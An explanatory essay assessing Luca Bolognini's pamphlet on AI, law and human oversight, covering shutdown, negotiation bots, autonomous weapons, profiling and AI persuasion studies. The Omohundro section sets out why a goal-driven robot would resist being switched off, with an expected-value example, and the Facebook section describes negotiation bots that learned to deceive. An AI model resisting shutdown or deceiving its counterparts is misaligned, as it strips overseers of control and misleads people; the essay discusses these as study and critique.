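# Luca Bolognini's "Follia artificiale" and its case for keeping human intelligence in charge of machines

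## The book, its author and its reception

*Follia artificiale* is a short polemical book about what intelligent machines may do to human freedom and the law. Luca Bolognini, an Italian lawyer who specialises in data protection, wrote it for general readers, and Rubbettino published it in Italian and English in the summer of 2018. The Italian title means "artificial madness", and the English title, *A.I. – Artificial Insanity*, plays on the abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Bolognini argues that smart objects and algorithms are beginning to think, make rules and choose in people's place, and that the law must keep human beings above them.

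In *A.I. – Artificial Insanity*, Bolognini (2018) calls the work a pamphlet, which in Italian means a polemical tract, and dates both language versions to 12 July 2018. The online bookshop bSmart lists the English e-book under 29 June. Both dates fall a few weeks after the European Union's new privacy regulation began to apply, and Bolognini spends a good part of the book criticizing that regulation.

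The two editions have different subtitles. Rubbettino's *Robot troppo umani, umani troppo artificiali* (2018), the notice for a public presentation of the book, gives the Italian one as *Riflessioni per la resistenza dell'intelligenza umana* ("reflections for the resistance of human intelligence"). In the English subtitle, they are reflections on its resilience. Resilience is the capacity to take a blow and recover, and does not imply an opponent. *Resistenza* can mean something close to that (engineers use the word for the strength of a material), but it is also the Italian name for the partisan movement of the Second World War, and the preposition *per* ("for") makes the book a contribution to a struggle. The Italian subtitle suits the text better, since Bolognini ends his last chapter by calling readers to a fight.

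The book has nine chapters. Judging by their titles, the first two are about coming to grips with artificial things and staying at a safe distance from them. Chapter 3 introduces artificial insanity, and chapter 4 turns to digital profiling and what it does to freedom. The titles of the next four mention a "digital subconscious" (chapter 5), "crowdprivacy" and "3D privacy" (chapter 6), data as a kind of money (chapter 7) and "Me-Reporters", who move between privacy and free expression (chapter 8). Chapter 9 deals with war and peace and proposes a "rule of human law". Bolognini circulated chapters 3, 4 and 9 in full to members of the European AI Alliance, a forum on AI policy that the European Commission set up in 2018. Those three chapters contain the case about machines and law, from the danger in chapter 3 to the remedy in chapter 9.

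Bolognini writes like a newspaper columnist. Chapter 3 begins with a tirade against know-it-alls on social media, whom he compares to piranhas, and he admits halfway through that he is being sexist about them. He says he will avoid jargon and erudition, and he gives the sociologist Max Weber and the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig only a sentence or two each. The publisher promises people outside law and technology a few hours' easy reading, in a description reprinted on the e-book library Perlego's page for *A.I. – Artificial Insanity* (2018). The book is therefore a poor place to look for proof, and a fair reader has to separate the jokes from the claims Bolognini means to defend, which he does not always make easy. After a page of talking objects, for example, he asks whether he is exaggerating, answers that he may be, and then warns the reader not to be too sure.

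### A lawyer who works mostly for companies

Bolognini was born in 1979, has a law degree from Bologna and is a member of the Rome bar. The Legal 500's *Luca Bolognini*, a directory profile whose text his own firm supplied, describes him as a founding partner of that firm, ICT Legal Consulting, which has offices in Italy and in other countries including Finland, Kenya and Australia. He was also president for years of the Italian Institute for Privacy and Data Valorisation, founded in 2008. Chambers' *About Luca Bolognini*, another legal directory profile, now lists him as president emeritus. The institute's name pairs protecting data with getting economic value out of it ("valorisation"), which is roughly Bolognini's own position.

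By 2018 Bolognini had a long list of technical publications. His profile in The Legal 500 includes a 2016 volume on the EU's privacy regulation, which it calls the first Italian commentary on that law, and a chapter from the same year on connected objects and "3D privacy", a phrase he used again in the title of the pamphlet's sixth chapter. He taught privacy law at the University of Teramo from 2010 to 2019 and advised EU research projects on ethics and privacy. In the year of the pamphlet he also contributed to two books for the legal publisher Giuffrè, one on civil liability for data processing and cybercrime and the other on changes to the Italian privacy code.

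Bolognini trained in administrative and constitutional law, the branches that deal with public power. He mentions this in chapter 3 to explain why he says little about whether robots will destroy jobs and much more about who holds power over whom.

In chapter 4, Bolognini writes that some 80% of his work is for businesses. He spends the other 20% studying how the law can best protect individuals, as a scholar and an adviser to research projects, not as anybody's lawyer. He gives these figures to head off the charge that he is prejudiced against companies that make money from data. He says he has nothing against them in principle, and he promises a tirade later in the book against "privacy hardliners".

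Bolognini's work as a lawyer advising companies counts somewhat in his favour, since he has no obvious reason to alarm his clients' customers. He also sees from the inside projects that most critics know from press reports. He writes, for instance, that the connected-object projects he handles in finance, industry and retail involve so many separate firms that he finds it hard to say who is liable for what. This is a useful observation, but it rests on his word because he names no project and describes no contract. However, a lawyer who advises companies on following new rules may also benefit from them. His firmest demands concern constitutions, the algorithms of public bodies and the design of machines, while a critic with other clients might have started with the trade in personal data.

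### Europe in 2017 and 2018

Judging by the news he refers to, Bolognini wrote much of the book in the second half of 2017. Shops and the law were both changing in Europe at the time.

The first was the spread of the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects with sensors, software and a network connection. In a connected thermostat, for example, a sensor measures the room's temperature, software on the device or on a distant server compares it with what the household usually likes, and the heating comes on without anyone touching it. The object needs very little computing power of its own because it can use that of a data centre, a building full of servers, through cloud computing. Bolognini stresses that an object that looks simple and harmless can behave as cleverly as the machines behind it, and that its owner cannot tell how clever that is by looking at it.

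Bolognini asks his readers to imagine the same treatment for almost everything, from forks and toothbrushes to rosary beads and catheters, and eventually human blood and tissue. He expected all this "within a few short years", which was too bold a forecast. Connected toothbrushes and door locks have become ordinary goods, but most forks are still not connected. His argument requires only that some objects collect data about people and then act on those people, as a connected door lock does.

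The second change was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds organisations in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Most of its duties fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A supermarket chain that runs a loyalty card is a controller. A company that stores the card records for the chain is a data processor and has narrower duties. The controller must obey the rules and be able to show a public authority that it has done so, which the regulation calls accountability.

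Bolognini has two doubts about how well this will work. The first is that a German or Spanish authority can formally fine a company in Indonesia but, he writes, can do little if Indonesia refuses to help. The second doubt matters more for the book. Every controller the law had recognised so far was a human being or an organisation run by human beings; even in a limited company, people vote on decisions. Bolognini thinks that objects which collect data, pass it to one another and act on the result will not fit that model, because a search for the legally responsible person may lead to a long chain of firms and devices.

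The EU had no law specifically on artificial intelligence in 2018. It adopted one, the AI Act, in 2024.

### The thesis

Bolognini comes closest to stating his thesis when he recounts an argument with fellow radicals, who campaign for individual liberty against the state. He asked why they did not also campaign against the power of algorithms. Astonished, they told him he sounded like a Neo-Luddite, a modern follower of the English workers who broke textile machines in the early nineteenth century. Bolognini replied that the machines of that time replaced manual work, while artificial intelligence "replaces our thoughts, rules and volition".

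The rest of the book's case builds on this reply. If a machine merely does a job, the law has to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Bolognini thinks tighter compulsory insurance could handle this minor matter, and he is impatient with colleagues who keep debating it. But if the machine decides whether a door opens or whether a taxpayer looks suspicious, it exercises something like power over people, and he wants the law to treat it like other holders of power. He most fears "artificial insanity", his name for highly intelligent machines that act erratically or with a cold logic that ignores human beings. In response, he proposes a "rule of human law", under which machines are answerable to human-made law.

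The contrast between hand and mind is less clear than Bolognini's reply to the radicals suggests. Traffic lights took over a decision from police officers long ago, and few people feel ruled by them. He makes the point better a page or so earlier, when he discusses software that flags possible tax evaders. As long as people wrote the criteria, he says, a taxpayer could object to someone's choices. He then asks what happens when something other than a person has written them. On this view, a machine may make decisions, as a traffic light does, provided that a person set the rule and can be made to justify it. This claim is narrower than the slogan about thoughts and volition, and easier to defend.

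### Reception

The book seems to have received no independent reviews in Italian or English and no citations in law journals. The only visible response is one presentation and one interview, though a newspaper or trade site may have carried a notice that is now hard to find.

The book was presented on 17 November 2018 at the BookCity Milano book festival, in a room at the Milan stock exchange. The event's title translates as "Robots too human, humans too artificial", with a subtitle about what would become of rights and freedoms in the "all digital" era. Rubbettino's notice lists Bolognini as the only speaker and his own institute as the organiser, so the event is a poor measure of outside interest in the book.

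Three months later, the Catholic news agency AgenSir interviewed Bolognini on the sidelines of a conference on new technologies at the Università Europea di Roma. A diocese in Lombardy republished the interview as *Intelligenza artificiale* (Diocesi di Cremona, 2019). The interviewer refers to the "recent pamphlet", asks Bolognini why he took up artificial madness, and remarks that his view is in some respects humanistic. That friendly remark is about the closest anyone outside his circle came to an assessment in print.

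Answering questions about the book, Bolognini said he wanted to look at intelligence from a "pathological" point of view, even where it is not human, and to examine how people lose their bearings when they use it. He insisted on keeping the two together. The second aim is easy to miss because the title, which means "artificial madness", seems to refer only to machines, but it extends the "madness" to their users as well.

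He was also more cautious in the interview about what the law should do. He told AgenSir that the GDPR was a first step and not entirely adequate, which agrees with the book. But he added that an overly rigid or bureaucratic reading of its principles could outlaw any large-scale analysis of data, and he called such legal fundamentalism as dangerous as the denial of privacy. He said Europe needed legal limits that would not hold back research, but in the text that Diocesi di Cremona published, he said he did not know exactly where to set them. That answer is to be expected from a lawyer with clients like his, but it is also an honest reply to a hard question, and the pamphlet has few like it.

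Bolognini predicted that data protection law would increasingly become the law of artificial intelligence, because it governs the data that intelligent processing depends on. Italy's parliament was about to choose four new members of the national privacy authority, and he said they would therefore have to understand connected objects and artificial intelligence. He added that his institute was drafting proposals to put to parliament and then to the authority for its 2019–2026 term.

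## What Bolognini means by artificial insanity

Bolognini uses "artificial insanity" for two different dangers and never defines it in a single sentence. In chapter 3, he means machines that behave erratically because their calculations have become too complex and they have become too sensitive. He imagines a neurotic refrigerator, a spiteful robot and a machine in love. His most serious example is a remote medical system that kills a patient with a double dose of insulin. He writes that the software may have run amok or mixed up the data, or that perhaps it is sulking. Mixed-up data is an ordinary fault that engineers already test for. The sulking is mostly a joke, but he expects something like it eventually.

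The other danger appears on the last page of chapter 9, where Bolognini writes that perfect abstract calculation is closer to insanity than human feelings and rules are, with all their flaws. A machine can be insane in this sense while working exactly as its designers intended. Suppose the insulin system is given the goal of keeping a hospital's costs down, and it correctly calculates that letting the most expensive patients die would save the most. Better maintenance might prevent the accidental overdose, but protecting these patients would require somebody to change the system's goal or take the decision away from it. Bolognini moves between the two dangers without telling the reader, so it helps to call the first breakdown and the second cold calculation.

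Bolognini admits that he seems to have contradicted himself, since machines take offence and fall in love in the early chapters, while the robots in chapter 9 cannot feel fear or compassion. He replies that machines may well come to have emotions, but that these will be inhuman and consequently less humanitarian, with less regard for what people need and hope for. The "consequently" is unjustified, because "inhuman" can mean either "not belonging to human beings" or "cruel". A dog's attachment to its owner is inhuman only in the first sense. Bolognini does not try to explain why a machine's emotions should be indifferent to people.

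### The argument in order

Bolognini's case against trusting machines is spread over chapters 3 and 9. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can control machines as long as the machines are rational.
2. Very complex machines become unpredictable, so people cannot count on their staying rational.
3. Fear, pain and conscience restrain human beings in a conflict much more than reason does.
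4. The worst atrocities came from hyper-rationality, which is Bolognini's word for treating people through abstract formulas and categories that erase what is particular to each.
5. Imperfect human judgment is therefore safer than perfect calculation.

In chapter 3, Bolognini treats rationality as what keeps machines safe, but in chapter 9 he blames an excess of it for the worst crimes in history. He does not mention this tension. He could reply that by a "rational" machine in chapter 3 he means only one that obeys its owner. But then a rational machine could still do monstrous things, and control over it would protect people only if the person in control were decent.

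### Whether people can control a rational machine

Ten years before the book, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro raised a serious objection to the claim that rational machines are controllable. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argues that even a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. He counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Because the robot can't play chess when it is off, staying on nearly always serves its goal better, so it will act to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this easily, while some adults in his audiences have stood up red in the face to dispute it.

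Even a small chance of blocking the off switch would be reason enough for the robot to try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. A way of blocking the switch that works one time in ten is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 games on average, while giving in is worth none. This calculation doesn't depend on fear or malice. The result changes only if blocking the switch counts against the robot's goal, for instance because the designers have included a large penalty for obstructing the owner.

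Bolognini expects machines to become capricious as they grow more complex, but Omohundro expects them to become more consistent as they grow more capable. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and use up its money, and others can exploit it. A machine that can rewrite its own software therefore has a reason to remove such faults. Omohundro finds the resulting consistency alarming, and he compares his coldly calculating robot to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

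Omohundro has critics too. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the possibilities that its programmers gave it to search. The program compares only moves on a board, so it cannot prefer any outcome that involves the plug in the wall. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but it does not apply well to a robot that plans its movements around a room, or to software that can send messages and run other programs, because the possibilities that such systems search already include things people might do to them.

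Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects instead that Omohundro's kind of argument treats AI too much like an animal shaped by evolution. It argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside, and need not develop any ambition to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it has games to win, not because it has a survival instinct. And by specifying "properly designed" systems, the article concedes most of his point, since he says the trouble comes unless people design the robot very carefully.

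Bolognini is therefore too quick to find rationality reassuring. Whether people can control a rational machine depends on its goal and abilities. By the same reasoning, a robot could protect itself without feeling anything, which undermines his remark in chapter 9 that robots have almost no instinct for self-preservation because they feel no fear. These objections don't make his general alarm unreasonable. He comes close to Omohundro's view when he warns governments and technology companies against creating "artificial Gods", machines that would be stronger, more knowledgeable and longer-lasting than people, and able to govern them. He writes that it would not be essential whether such a machine had a good or bad character.

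### The Facebook chatbots

Bolognini illustrates the idea of machines going haywire with a 2017 story. Newspapers around the world reported that two Facebook chatbots had invented their own language and that researchers had shut them down. He is rightly suspicious of the story, and says that the chatbots had apparently just stalled because of a programming bug, though people should expect such an event to really happen in future. But his explanation does not match the researchers' own account either.

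In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to ten points, and neither scored without a deal. The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then had one copy practise against another and adjusted it after each conversation to make choices that led to high scores more likely. When they adjusted both copies, the messages drifted away from human language, presumably because the score did not reward readable English. So they left one copy fixed as an imitator of people and gave the other a round of training on human examples after every four rounds of practice.

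So the two programs were adjusting to each other based on a score that left out something the researchers cared about, not stalling or plotting. This problem is common in machine learning and has an ordinary remedy.

The same experiment contains a better example for Bolognini. In one negotiation, two hats were worth five points each to the program, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. It began by asking for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession and finished with both hats and the full ten points. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed any bluffing. They write that their agents learnt to deceive "simply by trying to achieve their goals".

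The program that bargained hardest was trained to score points, and it simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing each reply. It averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2. However, only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, against 77% for the program that only imitated people. Many of its partners walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept repeating the same demand. Their refusal lost them points, but it was also the only thing that lost the program any. Bolognini might have welcomed that result, given how much he trusts human sentiment.

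In chapter 9, Bolognini argues more generally that neural networks, exactly like human brains, are predictable only as a matter of probability. This is partly true. The Facebook programs picked their words by weighted chance, so the same opening could lead to different conversations. But designers add that kind of randomness and can remove it. A harder problem is that nobody can tell by examining a trained network what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

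Unpredictability is a real problem, especially in a car or a hospital, but it is different from madness. A strong chess program makes moves that surprise its own programmers, but they can still predict with some confidence that it will beat them, because it consistently plays to win. Psychiatric terms obscure this difference and lead people to ask the wrong question about a dangerous machine. An engineer wants to know which cases the tests missed and what the system was aiming at, and calling it "neurotic" explains neither. Bolognini is more sensible about the stakes. He writes that people can put up with a few surprises from a robot that only makes dinner or juice, but not from one that carries weapons.

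### Fear, conscience and atrocity

Bolognini's most personal argument is about what holds people back from violence. He writes that humans are born small and defenceless, feel fear from the start and have to build up courage day by day, whereas robots start out with courage and weapons ready-made. Because robots feel neither physical nor moral pain, they have no fear and, he concludes, no conscience. As a lawyer used to conflict, he adds that what people call reasonableness has more to do with sentiment than with reason. His evidence is conscientious objection and the stories his grandparents' generation told about the Second World War. He concedes that nobody can know how many lives conscience has saved.

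Conscience has certainly stopped some killing, but the argument is weak where it ties conscience to fear. A frightened sentry is more likely to fire on a car that fails to stop. Conscientious objectors have often had to overcome fear, because refusing to fight has meant prison and sometimes execution. Taking fear away from a soldier would thus remove one cause of killing and perhaps one obstacle to refusing orders. A machine's lack of fear is therefore poor evidence about what it will do, though this doesn't mean the machine has a conscience.

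Bolognini has to explain why humans, who have fear and conscience, have done such terrible things. In chapter 4, after discussing how the Nazis used profiling in the camps, he admits in a parenthesis that human wickedness is at odds with his arguments against artificial intelligence. He in effect replies in chapter 9, where he says he feels that even the most heinous war crimes owed less to rage, jealousy or greed than to hyper-rationality. Nazism, in his account, assumed that abstract scientific formulas could become rules for society. He similarly regards holy war as too rational, not irrational, because it turns theology into a system of government.

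The description hyper-rational fits crimes that officials planned and administered with lists and timetables. It fits others badly, including the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which Bolognini names among the horrors of the twentieth century. He has a point about categories, because Rwandan identity cards stated each holder's ethnic group and so helped killers at roadblocks choose their victims. But broadcasters had also spent months stirring up fear and hatred, and many people killed neighbours they knew by name. Calling the whole genocide hyper-rational leaves out much of what moved the killers.

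What Bolognini calls too much rationality often looks like a bad theory that people applied without allowing exceptions. Nazi racial science, for example, was false, and a careful reasoner would have rejected it. An accurate calculation can still do harm if it serves a cruel purpose, as with the imaginary hospital, but then the purpose is to blame. His reply also makes the argument hard to test. If every atrocity counts as machine-like behavior and every act of mercy as human, no historical evidence could count against human judgment.

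In *L'agire macchinico fra natura e artificio*, a paper on legal philosophy, Pier Giuseppe Puggioni (2026) challenges the same point in a different way. He is not writing about Bolognini, but he examines what he calls the argument from consciousness, which holds that people should keep certain decisions from machines because only people are conscious. Puggioni finds this position reasonable and does not defend uncontrolled AI in courts or public offices. He objects that lawyers and ethicists usually take consciousness for granted without saying what it is.

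Puggioni finds two assumptions behind the argument. The first is that nature and artifice are separate. He counters with Francis Bacon's view that artificial things differ from natural ones only in what brings them about, not in their form or essence. The second is that being human is the same as being able to act with intention. He cites Leibniz's point that people often reason with symbols without having every step in mind, as in arithmetic, so awareness cannot be the whole of human thought. He also notes that Kant applied the moral law to all rational beings, who need not all be human even if all humans are rational. Puggioni accepts that it would be absurd to credit machines with moral freedom on Kant's terms, but he concludes that the argument from consciousness works as ideology because it protects liberal law's picture of the free, responsible individual from criticism.

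Some of this applies to Bolognini. Italian uses one word, *coscienza*, for both consciousness and conscience, and he moves from the first to the second when he infers from a robot's lack of feeling that it has no moral restraint. Puggioni also asks whether writers mean a temporary or a permanent difference between people and machines. Bolognini wavers on this. He says robots do not feel moral pain, "not yet at least", but he wants people to stay above machines for good. The charge of ideology seems less damaging, since one can want people to make certain decisions, and to answer for them, without a theory of consciousness.

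Bolognini has better grounds for claiming that it is dangerous to remove everyone who might refuse to go along with a decision than for the general rule that "imperfect human judgment is safer than perfect calculation." The general rule does not follow, because people have done too much harm with their judgment. The narrower claim is strongest in his example of robot soldiers.

### Robot soldiers

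In the summer of 2017 more than a hundred specialists in artificial intelligence, including Elon Musk, sent an open letter to the United Nations asking it to prevent an arms race in "killer robots". Bolognini discusses the letter in chapter 9 and adds his own worry that battles could become larger and more intense, because people tire after about twelve hours and have to fight in shifts, while robots could go on much longer. He also highlights the letter's warning that events would move too fast for people even to understand what was happening.

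Bolognini's best point is about speed, because it requires no theory about the minds of machines. A commander cannot reconsider an attack that is over before anyone has understood it, even if the weapon is perfectly reliable.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued nearly the opposite of what Bolognini says about fear. In his view, a robot need not put its own survival first, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. It also does not panic or avenge a dead friend. Arkin thinks such machines could in principle obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He spoke about the ethics of military robots just before Omohundro's 2008 lecture, and ended by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines instead. Omohundro opened by replying that even chess robots could be harmful. Omohundro's argument is a problem for both Arkin and Bolognini,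 because a robot that must survive to complete its mission has a reason to shoot first unless its designers rule that out.

The massacre at My Lai in 1968 gives some support to both sides. American soldiers, many of them angry and frightened after losing comrades to mines, killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Arkin's robots would not have had those motives. But what an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw there appalled him, so he landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and got the villagers out. Arkin is more persuasive about crimes that soldiers commit in panic or revenge, and Bolognini about crimes that their commanders order. Software could block an unlawful shot, but a government that wanted a massacre might control the software. With human soldiers, it would at least have to find enough people willing to carry out the massacre.

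Bolognini's claim that armed forces do not leave targeting to neural networks at all is now out of date. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that armed forces were using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI in targeting. Magnus Løvold (2026) quotes her in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, his account of a conference in Geneva that month where governments tried and failed to start negotiating a treaty.

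The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. According to Løvold, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen governments had backed a one-year deadline. Russia and the United States then weakened the text step by step. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

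The nations gave themselves until 2028 and did not commit to the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, thinks governments serious about one will now have to pursue it outside the convention.

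## Profiling and tailored persuasion as threats to free choice

In chapter 4, Bolognini turns from killer robots, which most readers will never encounter, to the data collection they encounter daily. Companies and public bodies gather data about people and use it to decide what those people see and pay.

Bolognini distinguishes "dossiering", which means gathering information about one person, from "profiling", which in his strict sense means assigning that person to a general category, such as blondes, chess players or Swedes. A shop that records a woman's purchases of folic acid and a pram has a dossier on her, and it profiles her when it files her under "expectant mothers".

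Bolognini worries about the compiling of dossiers, because it lets somebody know too much about somebody else, but he thinks profiling is worse. He argues that each human being is unique and that it is very hard to violate the rights of a person one sees in full. Profiling puts people into categories, which flatten them like the playing-card soldiers in *Alice in Wonderland* and make it easy to wrong all of them at once. This is his objection to applying hyper-rationality to databases.

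Bolognini cites as evidence the Nazi concentration camps, where a pink triangle marked homosexual men, a purple one Jehovah's Witnesses and a red one political prisoners, and letters showed nationality. He calls this profiling in the true sense of the word. He believes Europe has privacy law mainly because of such memories, and less because a common market needs data to move freely across borders.

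The markings show how categories help people to organise cruelty, but they are weaker evidence that profiling is more dangerous than keeping detailed files on individuals. The East German secret police got to know dissidents in intimate detail and used that knowledge to break up their marriages and ruin their careers.

### The definition in the GDPR

Bolognini writes that he nearly fell off his chair when he read the GDPR's definition of profiling. Article 4(4) defines it as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict things like performance at work, health, reliability or movements. He thinks this describes only compiling dossiers on people, and that the legislators had forgotten what profiling is.

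The wording does not support him. A company that only collects and stores a customer's purchases is not profiling under Article 4(4), although other parts of the GDPR still apply to it. Evaluation and prediction start once data has been collected, and a prediction about one person usually depends on what similar people have done. The EU's data protection authorities read the definition this way in guidance they finalised in February 2018, which describes profiling as evaluating people's characteristics to place them in a category. Bolognini is more convincing when he asks why profiling has to be automated, since clerks who sorted people by hand, including those in the camps, would fall outside the definition.

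Bolognini gets some support from the legal scholars Lagioia and Sartor (2020), who explain in *Profilazione e decisione algoritmica* how a profiling system works. The system first identifies characteristics, such as a type of education and job history, shared by people who are more likely than average to default on their debts. It can then infer that a new applicant with the same characteristics is probably a bad risk. Lagioia and Sartor point out that Article 4(4) covers the judgment about the applicant but not the building of the group profile. Bolognini fears the act of putting a person into a category, which the definition does cover, so the gap they identify is real but is not the one he complains of.

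The GDPR also has a provision that is more directly relevant to the camps, though he doesn't discuss it in this chapter. Article 9 restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things, which covers much of what the triangles stood for.

### "Our governments and companies are harmless"

Bolognini expects readers to object that companies only want to make money and that democratic states look after their citizens. He replies first that companies and governments make mistakes, including discriminatory ones, which is why courts and independent authorities exist to correct them. Second, private databases may not stay private, since many governments can demand access, and not always through a judge. He mentions the long dispute over such access between the US government and Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and Google. (In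 March 2018 Congress settled part of it by requiring American providers that receive a valid legal order to hand over data they control, even when they store it abroad.) Third, democracies can fall, and a peaceful country can change very fast.

The last two replies are strongest together, because a database can outlast the government that built it. Before the German invasion of 1940, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and in March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry to destroy the cards. This is very good evidence for Bolognini's warning but bad evidence for his view that profiling is the worse of the two steps, since the occupiers already had their categories and needed the files.

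Bolognini does not want to abolish profiling. He wrote the chapter just after a terrorist attack killed someone he knew, and he thinks automated processing can help prevent such attacks. He asks for more security and more privacy, but does not say how to get both.

Simple arithmetic weakens his position here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 people in a country of 60 million are planning attacks, and that a program flags 99% of them and only 1% of everybody else. It will flag 594 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. Police who treated everyone flagged as a plotter would be wrong almost every time, even with a program far more accurate than any they are likely to have.

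### One ticket at two prices, one car in two tones

Bolognini's first commercial example is a hypothetical website that sells air tickets. It uses data showing that User X spends freely and User Y is poor or careful with money to show X a higher price for the same ticket at the same moment. He offers this as an example of companies making mistakes, which is odd because the website is doing what its owner wants.

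Personal pricing, which Bolognini calls consumer discrimination, may well benefit the poorer buyer. Whether anyone loses depends on the seller's costs and what each buyer would pay. Suppose a seat on a flight costs the seller €60 to provide, X would pay up to €200 and Y up to €90. If the seller must charge everyone the same, the best price is €200. Only X buys, and the profit is €140, compared with €60 from selling to both at €90. Personal prices then let Y fly for €90 and cost X nothing extra. But if Y would pay up to €150, the best single price is €150, for a profit of €180, and personal pricing costs X another €50.

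X can still refuse the ticket. The price may be unfair, but nobody has interfered with X's judgment, except by hiding the fact that other people pay less. Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when a price was personalised by automated decision-making, but not what other people pay.

Bolognini noticed that competition and consumer authorities were moving into privacy and imposing larger fines than privacy authorities did. One of his examples is the European Commission's €110 million fine against Facebook for giving misleading information, during the review of its merger with WhatsApp, about whether it could match the two services' user accounts. Bolognini gives the amount as €100 million and, more importantly, wrongly says the fine was for merging the user data.

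His other example, which bears more directly on free choice, involves two users who both love sports cars. User X likes tough talk, while user Y prefers tenderness and philosophical musings. An advertiser who has analysed how each of them writes can show both the same car, in a gruff tone to X and a gentle one to Y. The advertiser can also match each advertisement to the hour when that user usually looks and the spot on the page where they look. The advertisement also blends in with the posts around it, a technique known as native advertising.

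Bolognini calls the result "digital circumvention", by which he means getting round a person's judgment with content shaped to their tastes, language and habits. The word is odd in English, but it may come from the Italian crime of *circonvenzione di incapace*, which is exploiting a minor or a mentally infirm person to make them do something legally harmful. If so, he is suggesting that tailored content can put a competent adult in a similar position.

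That seems too strong for the car advertisement. A good salesman also speaks gruffly to a gruff customer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets past that process by deceiving them. Matching someone's tone is hard to classify as either, because it tells no lie and gives no reason. The customer in the showroom can at least see the salesman at work, but X and Y never see each other's version of the advertisement, so neither is likely to notice that the tone was chosen for them.

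Both examples are also in tension with the first half of the chapter. Bolognini first warns that data processors will ignore what is particular to each person, but he then describes harms that depend on their detailed knowledge of those particulars. He partly admits this when he says that the ticket prices have more to do with dossiering. A law that followed his ranking literally and focused mostly on categories would do little to protect X and Y.

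### Experiments on tailored and hidden persuasion

Bolognini gives no evidence that matching a message to its reader makes it work better, and little existed in 2018. There is now a good deal of evidence about chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on the same kind of information plus nine personal details, including age, gender and party.

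Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made very little difference. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, and adding it increased this by 0.43. No method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more than personalisation did, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument to suit the listener's moral values, which sounds a lot like Bolognini's seduction techniques, worked worse than that basic instruction. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found no evidence that messages tailored to the individual did much better than a single generic one.

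These experiments do not test his exact scenario, since nobody studied the participants' vocabulary for months or picked the best hour to approach them. A chatbot also adapts to what people tell it, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations contained some tailoring. Still, if knowing the person were as powerful as he supposes, it would probably have added more than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues did find a danger that Bolognini did not foresee. The most persuasive models overwhelmed people with claims, and more of those claims were false. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

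His fear also depends on the persuasion being secret. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

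The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up while the open one talked about nothing else. But an advertiser who slips content in among other things has the same difficulty. Velez and colleagues add that people outside a survey can decline the long conversations that persuade best. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI beats expert human persuaders in studies, yet there is no sign of such effects in real politics.

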